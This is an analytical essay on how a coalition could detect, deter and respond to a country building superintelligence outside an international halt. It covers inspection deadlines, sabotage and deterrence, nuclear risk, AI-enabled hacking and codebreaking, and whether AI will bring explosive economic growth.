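The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives a member accused in a complaint 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council then calls for an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search anyone who leaves. The procedure could take about a week, plus the time the council needs to agree.

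An outsider has not accepted any of these rules and could refuse to let inspectors in. Even among members, the council has to be unanimous, the accused state has to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Inspecting a large state with many suspicious sites could use up that allowance.

Members could use force without waiting for the council. Under the draft, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take "protective actions" if they were necessary and proportionate. It would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the council would review the action afterwards. The coalition could therefore respond as quickly as its most determined member, but one government's mistaken intelligence could start a war. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for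 a ruling, but accept that no treaty can force them to.

Without rules agreed in advance, governments would have to improvise. One analyst's sketch of how Washington might react to a sudden fear of superintelligence allows two to four weeks to reach an emergency deal with China, which would hold for about three months while negotiators worked on a lasting one. The sketch is modeled on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and about 15 advisers made the main decisions in 13 days. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect.

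The estimate is a guess based mainly on the Cuban missile crisis, which was a favourable case. Kennedy had photographs of missile sites under construction, whereas the evidence of a covert AI project might be a power bill and an informant. Allies may also doubt the evidence. Roberts notes that many of them stopped trusting American claims about violations after the Reagan administration failed to prove that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Still, the estimate suggests that frightened governments could decide within a month, faster than the three months in the earlier example.

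### The steps of enforcement and how long they take

Once the coalition decided to act, it would start, under the MIRI draft, with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or there was no time for them, members could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force.

Sanctions are slow. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not accept the limits of the nuclear deal until 2015. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test, also in 2006, and still has its weapons. Sanctions on an AI project might work faster if they cut off something it needed every day, such as rented computing power abroad, but a government that had prepared for them would have its own chips.

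Cyberattacks can do damage without open war, but they take preparation. The United States and Israel reportedly developed Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. It delayed the programme without ending it. Air strikes are much quicker once a government has planned them. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and American aircraft joined nine days later. Both governments had spent years studying the targets, and the coalition would need similar preparation to strike within weeks of finding a data centre.

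The table shows how much a fast response would help. It gives the chance that the coalition finds a project early enough for its response to take effect, assuming, as before, a 30% chance of finding it each year.

| Outsider's time | Response takes 1 month | 9 months | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 years | 65% | 55% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 years | 83% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
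| 10 years | 97% | 96% | 94% | 83% |

Sanctions that take five years to work would usually be in time to stop a project that needs ten. If the project needs only three years, the coalition would have to use force or sabotage, and even if its response took just one month, it would find about a third of such projects too late. Planning strikes in advance helps most against fast projects, but it can't make up for poor intelligence gathering.

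These figures also assume that the response ends the project. An air strike destroys chips and buildings, but the researchers may survive and copies of the model's weights may be elsewhere. A small state that had smuggled in its chips might need years to replace them if the embargo held. A state that made its own chips could start again much sooner, unless the coalition also destroyed its factories. Under the draft, a member would have to end its action once the coalition certified that the dangerous work was over, once the state had verifiably given up or lost the equipment for it, or once that member decided that the threat had passed. If the state kept rebuilding, one strike could still turn into a long campaign.

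### Sabotage as a standing threat

Members might not need to attack if the outsider expected them to. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major powers may soon deter each other this way without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks. Delaney, summarising the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, writes that it could extend to strikes on data centres or the energy infrastructure that powers them.

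The coalition's threat has to work before the outsider builds superintelligence, because afterward the coalition would have no effective way to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers an attack can still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the loser of a race to human-level AI could not hit back, since the winner could dominate it in every field if the AI obeyed, and both sides would be ruined if it didn't.

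Barnett and Scher think that a regime of threatened sabotage may arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and damage it, and governments could deliberately improve both abilities. But *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress reliably than the strategy's proponents admit.

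Another difficulty is that the threat must be known and believed. *Against racing to AGI* warns that, as in nuclear deterrence, there may always be someone who doesn't get the message. It also predicts that the regime would be temporary, because better chips and methods would make dangerous projects smaller and harder to hit. RAND researchers have also criticised the strategy. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions how it would affect stability, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

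In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, supporters of deterrence reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. They expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to AI's importance as American ones. The RAND group had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The supporters answer that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence.

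The reply makes it plausible that governments would prepare, but it does not show that they would detect a project in time, which was the critics' main objection. A halt would help with detection, because inspectors would already know where members' chips were and members could pool their intelligence on outsiders. Governments would also not have to judge which projects were aggressive, since any large training run outside the agreement would be a violation.

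MIRI's team doubts that deterrence is enough even then, because some leaders may believe so strongly in the rewards of superintelligence that no threat would stop them. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) therefore compares the halt to a wartime alliance to defeat a threat, like the one the Western Allies and the Soviet Union formed despite their hostility to each other. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war. MIRI expects a halt to cost much less, and uses the comparison to show how much governments will spend when they feel in mortal danger.

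### Outsiders with nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, because the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. None of the enemies on MIRI's list of past alliances had nuclear weapons. Iraq did not have them when American and British aircraft bombed it in 1998, and Iran did not have them when it was bombed in 2025. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was developing its first atomic bomb in the 1940s or its hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, although the United States was ahead in both.

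*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack, then the prize must be worth at least

**V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π**

Suppose an attack would do the attacker 1 unit of harm and retaliation would do 100. With a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize for success must be worth about 12 units to justify the attack. With a 10% chance, it must be worth 910. Against a large arsenal the chance is close to zero, so almost no prize would be enough.

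The formula assumes that waiting is safe, as it roughly was during the Cold War. A coalition that expected an outsider to build superintelligence could not assume this. The coalition might also attack only data centres and hope that the outsider would not respond with nuclear weapons. Suppose that superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of extinction, that nuclear war would be a fifth as bad as extinction, and that a strike would certainly stop the project. Attacking would then be less dangerous than waiting if the chance of nuclear retaliation was below 50%. If members put the risk of extinction at 1%, this limit would fall to 5%. If a strike had a 50% chance of working, the two limits would fall to 25% and 2.5%.

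Extra warning makes little difference to the decision whether to attack. A coalition that learned of the project five years before it finished would have more time for diplomacy and sabotage, but if both failed, the risk of retaliation for an attack would be the same as after a one-year warning. The decision would depend mostly on how dangerous the coalition's leaders thought superintelligence was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders with no experience of such AI may dismiss it as science fiction, which lowers the risk of a preventive war but also makes them less likely to respond in time.

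The outsider's stock of chips also matters. A nuclear state with few chips, such as North Korea, would probably be slow to reach superintelligence, and the coalition could concentrate on cutting off its supplies. One with millions of chips and its own chip factories could get there quickly and be nearly immune to an embargo.

### Pressure from middle powers and through trade

The plan for a coalition of middle powers faces this problem from the start, because the United States and China would both be outside the coalition. The plan argues that nuclear rivals can reach a stable standoff, but that a state which automated AI research would gain a lead that kept growing. It calls for members to impose each penalty together, so that a superpower could predict the response to each step and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group.

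A critic of the plan objected that the United States could threaten or reward members one at a time until leaving early looked attractive, without retaliating against the whole group. One of the drafters conceded that the first version had not dealt with this and suggested heavy penalties for members that left. But the drafter relied more on members' conviction, arguing that a government would be hard to buy off if it expected even a successful American superintelligence to end its independence.

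Middle powers' dependence on the superpowers also makes the pressure harder to sustain. Three American companies provide at least 60% of the world's cloud computing, so in a trade war over AI many middle powers could lose services their economies rely on. But they have some leverage too. Forethought points to factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which powerful AI would need to affect the physical world, and to some middle powers' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It presents these as ways to bargain with the leading states, and does not recommend that middle powers develop leading AI themselves, since they would struggle to catch up with the United States.

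The middle powers therefore could not respond by resuming development and overtaking the outsider. They would have to persuade the superpowers or stop them by force. The same drafter thought that economic penalties might slow a superpower's programme enough for members to organise a military deterrent, and that this had a good chance of working. The coalition's nuclear-armed members could make such a threat, but they would face the same risk of retaliation, from an arsenal larger than their own.

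The United States has more leverage over China. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to choke off its supplies ("throttling") to get a mutual deal. This trade pressure would come before a halt, to bring in a country that would otherwise probably stay out. It is more likely to work then than after a breakout, because China would not yet have committed itself and could gain by agreeing.

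The threat is useful only if Washington has something left to withhold and would relent in exchange for a deal. In December 2026 the research firm Rhodium Group described American policy as at a crossroads between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly. Its *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a middle path more likely. If the United States enforced its controls fully whatever China did, they would slow China down, but Washington could not offer to ease them in exchange for a deal. If it traded them away, China would enter the halt with more chips and could reach superintelligence sooner after breaking the agreement.

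### Resuming development and the problem of idle data centres

If the members could neither persuade the outsider nor stop it, they could try to overtake it. This would end the halt, but they might prefer that to losing the race. Their chances would depend on how much of their lead remained when they noticed the outsider's project.

The analyst who sketched the emergency deal guessed that China was about six months behind the American frontier, but would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped, because there would be no new American advances to copy. If China resumed in secret, the United States would have that long to notice and restart. At a 30% yearly chance of detection, it would have a 26% chance of noticing within 10 months and a 34% chance within 14. It would then still have to rebuild its programme.

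Members could restart sooner in response to an outsider if they kept large data centres ready. In Gan's model of two rival countries, each month of delay in restarting shortens the sustainable pause by about four months, which is a strong reason to keep the chips connected and the staff employed. But the same data centres would also make it easier for a member to break out of the halt and race.

The danger could grow during the halt. If chips double every six months, as Gan assumes, each country would have 16 times as many two years into the halt as at its start. A member could then do a year's worth of its earlier computation in about three weeks. Progress would speed up by less, since researchers would still have to design experiments and learn from them, but a member that cheated would catch up in about half the time.

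Plan A shows the scale of the problem, although its data centres would be running permitted AI rather than sitting idle. The hidden project with 500,000 chips would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Suppose instead that a member expelled the inspectors and used 50 million chips already on its territory, a quarter of the world's total. The race would have needed about 100 million chips for one more year of research to reach superintelligence, so this member would need about two years even if its methods did not improve. Everyone would know on the first day, but the other members would have to stop a state that could well have nuclear weapons, or race it with their own chips.

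Scrapping the chips and chip factories instead would give members far more warning of a breakout, but it would leave them nothing to restart quickly if an outsider had kept its chips. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they think monitoring is feasible and that a longer warning would not clearly justify shutting off all AI chips.

Locks on the chips might ease the problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres to shut them down permanently, or that new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Another option is to put the data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. Forethought mentions the related idea of building American data centres where they would be easy to attack, such as in space.

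Each of these would slow a member that wanted to race, but some would also stop a member from responding alone. If an outsider broke out, the United States and China could approve each other's chips and resume together. If China cheated with hidden chips that had no locks, it could refuse to approve the American chips or disable them permanently. The United States could do the same to China's declared chips, but the hidden ones would keep running. Each country would therefore want some chips that the other could not disable, and keeping them would give both the unlocked stock that the system was supposed to eliminate.

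## Military gains short of superintelligence

As an outsider's AI improved, it might give the outsider better weapons or access to its rivals' computers years before it reached superintelligence. A member of the halt that expected this might quit to catch up, even if the coalition still had time to stop the outsider's project.

The intolerable gain is the smallest outsider advance that would make a member prefer leaving the halt to staying in it. For the halt to last, the coalition has to meet a stricter condition:

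**time to the intolerable gain > detection lag + response time**

The original condition is enough only if members would tolerate every military gain short of superintelligence. The table shows the chance that the coalition stops a project before it produces a given gain, assuming, as before, a 30% chance each year of finding the project and a response that takes nine months.

| When the outsider reaches the intolerable gain | Superintelligence takes 3 years | Superintelligence takes 10 years |
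|---|---|---|
| At superintelligence | 55% | 96% |
| Two-thirds of the way there | 36% | 88% |
| Halfway there | 23% | 78% |
| A third of the way there | 9% | 60% |

Members would differ in how large a military gain by an outside country they would accept before leaving the halt. The agreement in the MIRI draft could survive the loss of a small member but probably not the loss of the United States or China. A gain is also tolerable if members can offset it without leaving.

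### Why a member would act before it fell behind

Political scientists have long asked why a state that expects to grow weaker might fight while it still can. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models two states that share something valuable, such as territory. Either can go to war to try to take all of it, but war destroys part of it, so both would always prefer some peaceful division to fighting.

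Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute a territory. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance in a few years, and war would destroy 10% of the territory's value. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of the remaining 90%, or 63%. If it waits, the rising state can demand what it could then expect from a war, which is 60% of 90%, or 54%. That leaves the declining state with 46%, so it does better by fighting now. The rising state would be willing to promise to demand less, since war would hurt it too, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger.

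If Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys, the declining state prefers to fight when

**Δ(1 − d) > d**

This assumes that both states care about the future almost as much as the present. A shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys 10%, but no shift is large enough if war destroys more than half. The argument therefore has little force between states that could ruin each other with nuclear weapons.

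Members of a halt can respond to a rival's military gains by leaving and resuming AI development, which is less drastic than war. Suppose a member shares influence equally with a rival outside the halt and thinks that a renewed race would carry a 10% risk of losing everything. Its expected share of influence is 45% if it leaves and 50% minus whatever the rival gains if it stays, so it should leave if it expects staying to lose it more than five percentage points. If it puts the risk at 1%, the threshold is half a point. This calculation overstates the case for leaving because it assumes that leaving would prevent the loss entirely. Still, a military advance much too small to start a war could end a halt, and the governments least worried about superintelligence would leave first.

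In the simplest version of Powell's model, the balance of power shifts by itself. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals can see those investments clearly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making them, and peace holds. If rivals can't see them, the state may be tempted to build up in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. An AI project would be an investment of this kind. A weak outsider working in the open might back down under threat of war, but the threat wouldn't reach a hidden project, and a nuclear-armed outsider might not believe the threat.

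Political Violence at a Glance says this argument should calm fears of an American preventive war against China, because nuclear weapons are one of the easiest ways to gain a lot of power quickly and China already has them. But advanced AI might be another way, which would make the older argument relevant again.

Some scholars think models of shifting power predict too much war. In the *Peaceful Uncertainty* model, states can only estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and they fight less than they would if they knew what was coming. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state wouldn't reassure its rival by limiting its own future power, as states do when they accept demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. An outsider could promise not to use its AI for military purposes, but the promise would be hard to check because a model that writes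 ordinary software can also write code for cyberattacks.

Members might also tolerate a long series of small gains by an outsider. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which each concession strengthens the state that receives it. The other state keeps conceding instead of fighting, unless one concession causes a sudden jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. If an outsider advanced gradually, members might never have a clear moment to leave the halt.

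### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Hacking is the military use of AI with the most public evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged governments to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk.

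Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether AI can turn a flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, so higher spending may explain much of the rise. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with other AI tools.

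*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. But Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute's researchers could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Military command networks should be well defended, so the tests did not establish whether the model could attack the targets that matter most for a halt.

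Anthropic's lead did not last long. By mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Anthropic's model at finding bugs and writing attacks, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). During a halt, an outsider could keep such a lead for much longer, because members would not be developing a rival model.

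Hospitals, water plants and other essential services would suffer most. In August more than 100 companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also noted that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Attackers cannot use a flaw once defenders have fixed it, so a country can recover from this kind of disadvantage if it works fast enough.

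Members would do this best with AI about as good as the outsider's. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let them keep current AI applications that are safe. The September 2026 proposal would have them give up Mythos and GPT-6. An outsider that rebuilt a comparable model could then attack members who no longer had one. Lowering the halt level would delay superintelligence, but it could also let an outsider make an intolerable military gain sooner.

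If members kept their best defensive models, an outsider's better hacking alone would probably not break a halt. The danger would be greater if the outsider could disable a member's armed forces. Fearon thinks a state that could find every intrusion into its own systems and shut down its enemy's communications could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least briefly.

### Breaking encryption

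On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods.

The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so users will have to switch to other algorithms. The companies recommend the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that these discoveries do not affect and that should also withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

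Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". Governments, the actors a halt has to restrain, are therefore the likely users of such a discovery.

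An outsider that made the same discovery would have a strong reason to hide it, because its rivals would change their algorithms if they knew. Even if they did, the outsider could still read messages it had already recorded. It might also read the coalition's communications and learn when the coalition began to suspect its project. Codebreaking could therefore lengthen the detection lag as well as give the outsider a military advantage.

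Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, but Britain's deadline for switching its highest-priority systems over is the end of 2030. A country outside the halt that could break the old algorithms in 2028 might therefore find some of the most valuable targets still using them.

The replacements may have weaknesses too. In July Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither result affected systems in use.

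On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to the new quantum-resistant encryption standards. Because researchers expect attacks to improve, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to switch algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at codebreaking at about the best possible time. The world is already replacing its algorithms, and AI can test the new ones, but this would help little if AI undermined every hard problem that cryptography relies on.

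A break in one family of cryptographic algorithms would be a serious but temporary loss, which members could repair without resuming AI development. If an outsider could break all of them, members could no longer trust their ordinary communications. Fearon suggests that they could still protect their links to nuclear forces by adding random codes, printed on paper, that only the sender and receiver hold.

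### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

States hide nuclear weapons on submarines and road-mobile launchers so that they can hit back after an attack. An outsider that could find and destroy all of a member's nuclear weapons at once could threaten it without fear of nuclear retaliation. That ability would be far more decisive than better hacking or codebreaking.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have advanced by a century. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines, and before the last of them first went to sea, the technology for finding it would be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of its service. There is no public evidence that AI is close to making this possible.

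In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection edited for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon argues that a disarming nuclear strike would be hard to carry out. An attacker would have to find and hit many submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, and could never rehearse the whole operation. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work as planned.

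An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 separate targets would have only a 37% chance of destroying all of them. In the earlier example, where the attack did 1 unit of harm and retaliation did 100, the prize would have to be worth about 176 units to justify the attempt.

The defender could also make its nuclear forces harder to find and destroy. Fearon suggests decoys, and notes that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large inland lakes, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could likewise smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's territory or launch them from undersea drones near its rival's ports. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

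A reliable disarming strike is unlikely for these reasons, but members might leave the halt over much smaller military gains. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike succeeding, and that states might respond with costly or dangerous changes to their nuclear forces. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on four submarines, would have more to fear from better undersea sensing than the United States, which also has bombers and land-based missiles.

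Leaders would also have to act on what they believed about the technology. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the same collection, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller of RAND argues that such beliefs matter more for stability than the technology itself. A halt would probably end if a nuclear-armed member found it credible that a rival could disarm it, even if the attack would have failed.

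### Autonomous weapons and faster weapons research

Fearon notes that drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russia. More capable AI should make drones more effective, though Fearon guesses that it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground within reach of better-aimed weapons.

Countries without nuclear weapons that bordered a country outside the halt would have the most to lose. If China were outside, AI that improved its targeting could also help it disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But members could build drones too, and because the MIRI draft mainly restricts general-purpose AI, narrower military software would probably remain legal. Autonomous weapons might drive an exposed neighbour out of the coalition, but the United States and China could respond to them without abandoning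 the halt.

Faster weapons research would be harder to counter because it could improve many weapons at once. Pruet and colleagues argue that broad technological advances have often affected the balance of power more than any single weapon. The cryptographic discoveries show that AI can already make research advances with military value. But unlike codebreaking, which needs little more than mathematics and computers, a new missile needs factories, tests and trained crews.

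Armed forces may also adopt new technology slowly. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military offered new technology it cannot absorb is like someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Fearon expects the largest military gains from AI to go to whichever state best reorganises its defence industry, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

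These delays determine whether the stricter condition matters. Suppose an outsider gets AI that can design weapons after two years and superintelligence after three, and would need another five years after getting the weapon-designing AI to design, build and deploy a new weapon. Superintelligence would arrive four years before the weapon. If the outsider instead got the weapon-designing AI after four years and superintelligence after ten, the weapon would come first, in year nine. But by then the coalition would have had about a 95% chance of stopping the project.

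Weapons research is therefore most dangerous when done by a slow outsider that the coalition can find but can't stop, such as a nuclear-armed state with its own chip factories. Coalition members would see its forces improve every year and expect the threat to grow. This situation is close to the one in Powell's model, and it could plausibly end a halt before any new weapon was ready.

Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons than about governments doing so. If a country outside the halt had AI that spread this ability, it would endanger every member but would not necessarily become stronger itself. Members would gain little by leaving the halt to develop similar AI, and would have more reason to shut down the outside country's AI.

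### How large a gap members would accept

Nuclear-armed states have lived with very large military gaps. As Fearon points out, North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own. Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk. A member with secure nuclear forces could therefore fall well behind in conventional weapons and still protect its vital interests.

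The members of a coalition of middle powers would also be used to such gaps. They already live alongside an American military they could not defeat, and some depend on it for protection. Ordinary military superiority would give them little new reason to leave the coalition. They would worry more about AI that let a superpower overrule them without risk to itself.

The record of states tolerating military gaps without fighting is weak evidence that members of a halt would tolerate them without resuming development, because many of those states had no choice. North Korea can't match the American military however hard it tries. A state that can catch up often does, as the Soviet Union did when it built its own atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The two countries avoided war with each other but had an arms race, which would count as failure in a halt.

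Members' patience would depend on whether they could close the gap by means the halt permits. They could repair software, replace encryption algorithms, hide missiles more carefully and build more drones. All of this costs money, and Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if defending itself indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. But none of it requires AI beyond the halt level. If an outsider's AI kept producing new kinds of attack, however, members might be unable to keep up without better AI of their own.

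Under the MIRI draft, an outsider would have better AI than any member as soon as it passed the halt level. Under Plan A, however, members' AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, and Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with members' open projects. Such a project would be unlikely to give its owner a military lead from better AI until members stopped raising their limit.

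## Economic gains short of superintelligence

A country outside the halt could use better AI to grow richer without threatening anyone. The halting states would fall behind a little each year, and no single event would make them reconsider the halt. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the country that leads in AI could perhaps become dominant this way without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. The halting states might therefore struggle to justify sabotage, even if the AI behind the growth was well above the level the halt allows.

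Firms inside the halt might lose business to an outsider's firms and lobby their governments to leave it, and researchers and investors might move out. The outsider could later spend its extra wealth on its armed forces.

### How fast the gap would widen

*Introducing Plan A* gives an example in which both countries belong to the deal. If the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the US economy would gain about ninefold on China's in ten years, and the United States could easily crush China. The ratio between the two economies would rise by a quarter each year (2.5/2 = 1.25), and 1.25^10 is about 9.3. At growth rates of 4% and 3%, the US economy would gain only about 10% on China's over the same period.

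Suppose the two economies start out equal in size and each country spends 3% of its output on its armed forces. To match its rival's spending after ten years, the slower-growing country would have to spend 28% of its output in the first case and 3.3% in the second.

In the earlier example, a member that has half the influence and sees a 10% risk of losing everything in a renewed race should leave if staying would reduce its share by more than five percentage points. The table shows how long the member would take to lose those five points, under the crude assumption that influence follows output.

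| Outsider's yearly growth | Member's yearly growth | Outsider's relative gain after ten years | Time until the member's share falls from 50% to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 10% | 21 years |
| 5% | 3% | 21% | 10 years |
| 15% | 3% | 3-fold | 22 months |
| 150% | 100% | 9-fold | 11 months |

A member that expected the halt to last longer than the time in the last column might leave earlier or never sign. A member that put the risk of a race at only 1% would reach its limit of half a point in about two years, even in the slowest case.

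### Whether AI brings explosive growth

Nothing like the faster cases has happened yet. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending. Furman also sees signs that AI is raising productivity, though he calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects so far, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

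Many economists expect AI's economic effect to remain modest. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a study that asked economists and AI experts to suppose that AI would advance extremely fast by 2030. They still forecast US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. If a country outside the halt grew at 3.5% a year and the halting states grew at 2.4%, it would gain about 11% on them in ten years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists economists' reasons for caution, including ageing populations, limited supplies of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy.

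Other economists expect AI's abilities to improve explosively but don't expect economic output to do the same. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline, which would roughly double incomes in 15 years. For explosive growth, firms would have to automate quickly across the whole economy and find buyers for all the extra output, and people would have to keep spending mostly on things that machines can make. Automated research would also have to improve technology explosively, and cyberattacks would have to do little damage. Moll and Imas doubt that all of these conditions will be met together.

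People who work in AI often forecast much larger gains. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and an Anthropic researcher who expects the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, gives a more cautious range. In its modest scenario, AI makes US output 1.6% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, output is 32% higher and growth reaches 15% a year. The scenarios come without probabilities. They leave out robotics and some of the ways AI research could speed itself up, so growth could be faster still.

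The strongest case for explosive growth comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), which uses US data on what 398 industries buy from each other to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce its own machines and buildings if robots and AI did all the work. With today's technology, the economy could double in about a year if all output were reinvested, or in about two years at a moderate savings rate. On this argument, anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen.

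Growth would start more slowly, because the present economy makes too few machines and metals. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that energy production, which it uses as the best single measure of the economy's size, would double four to five years after full automation. The next doubling would take about half as long.

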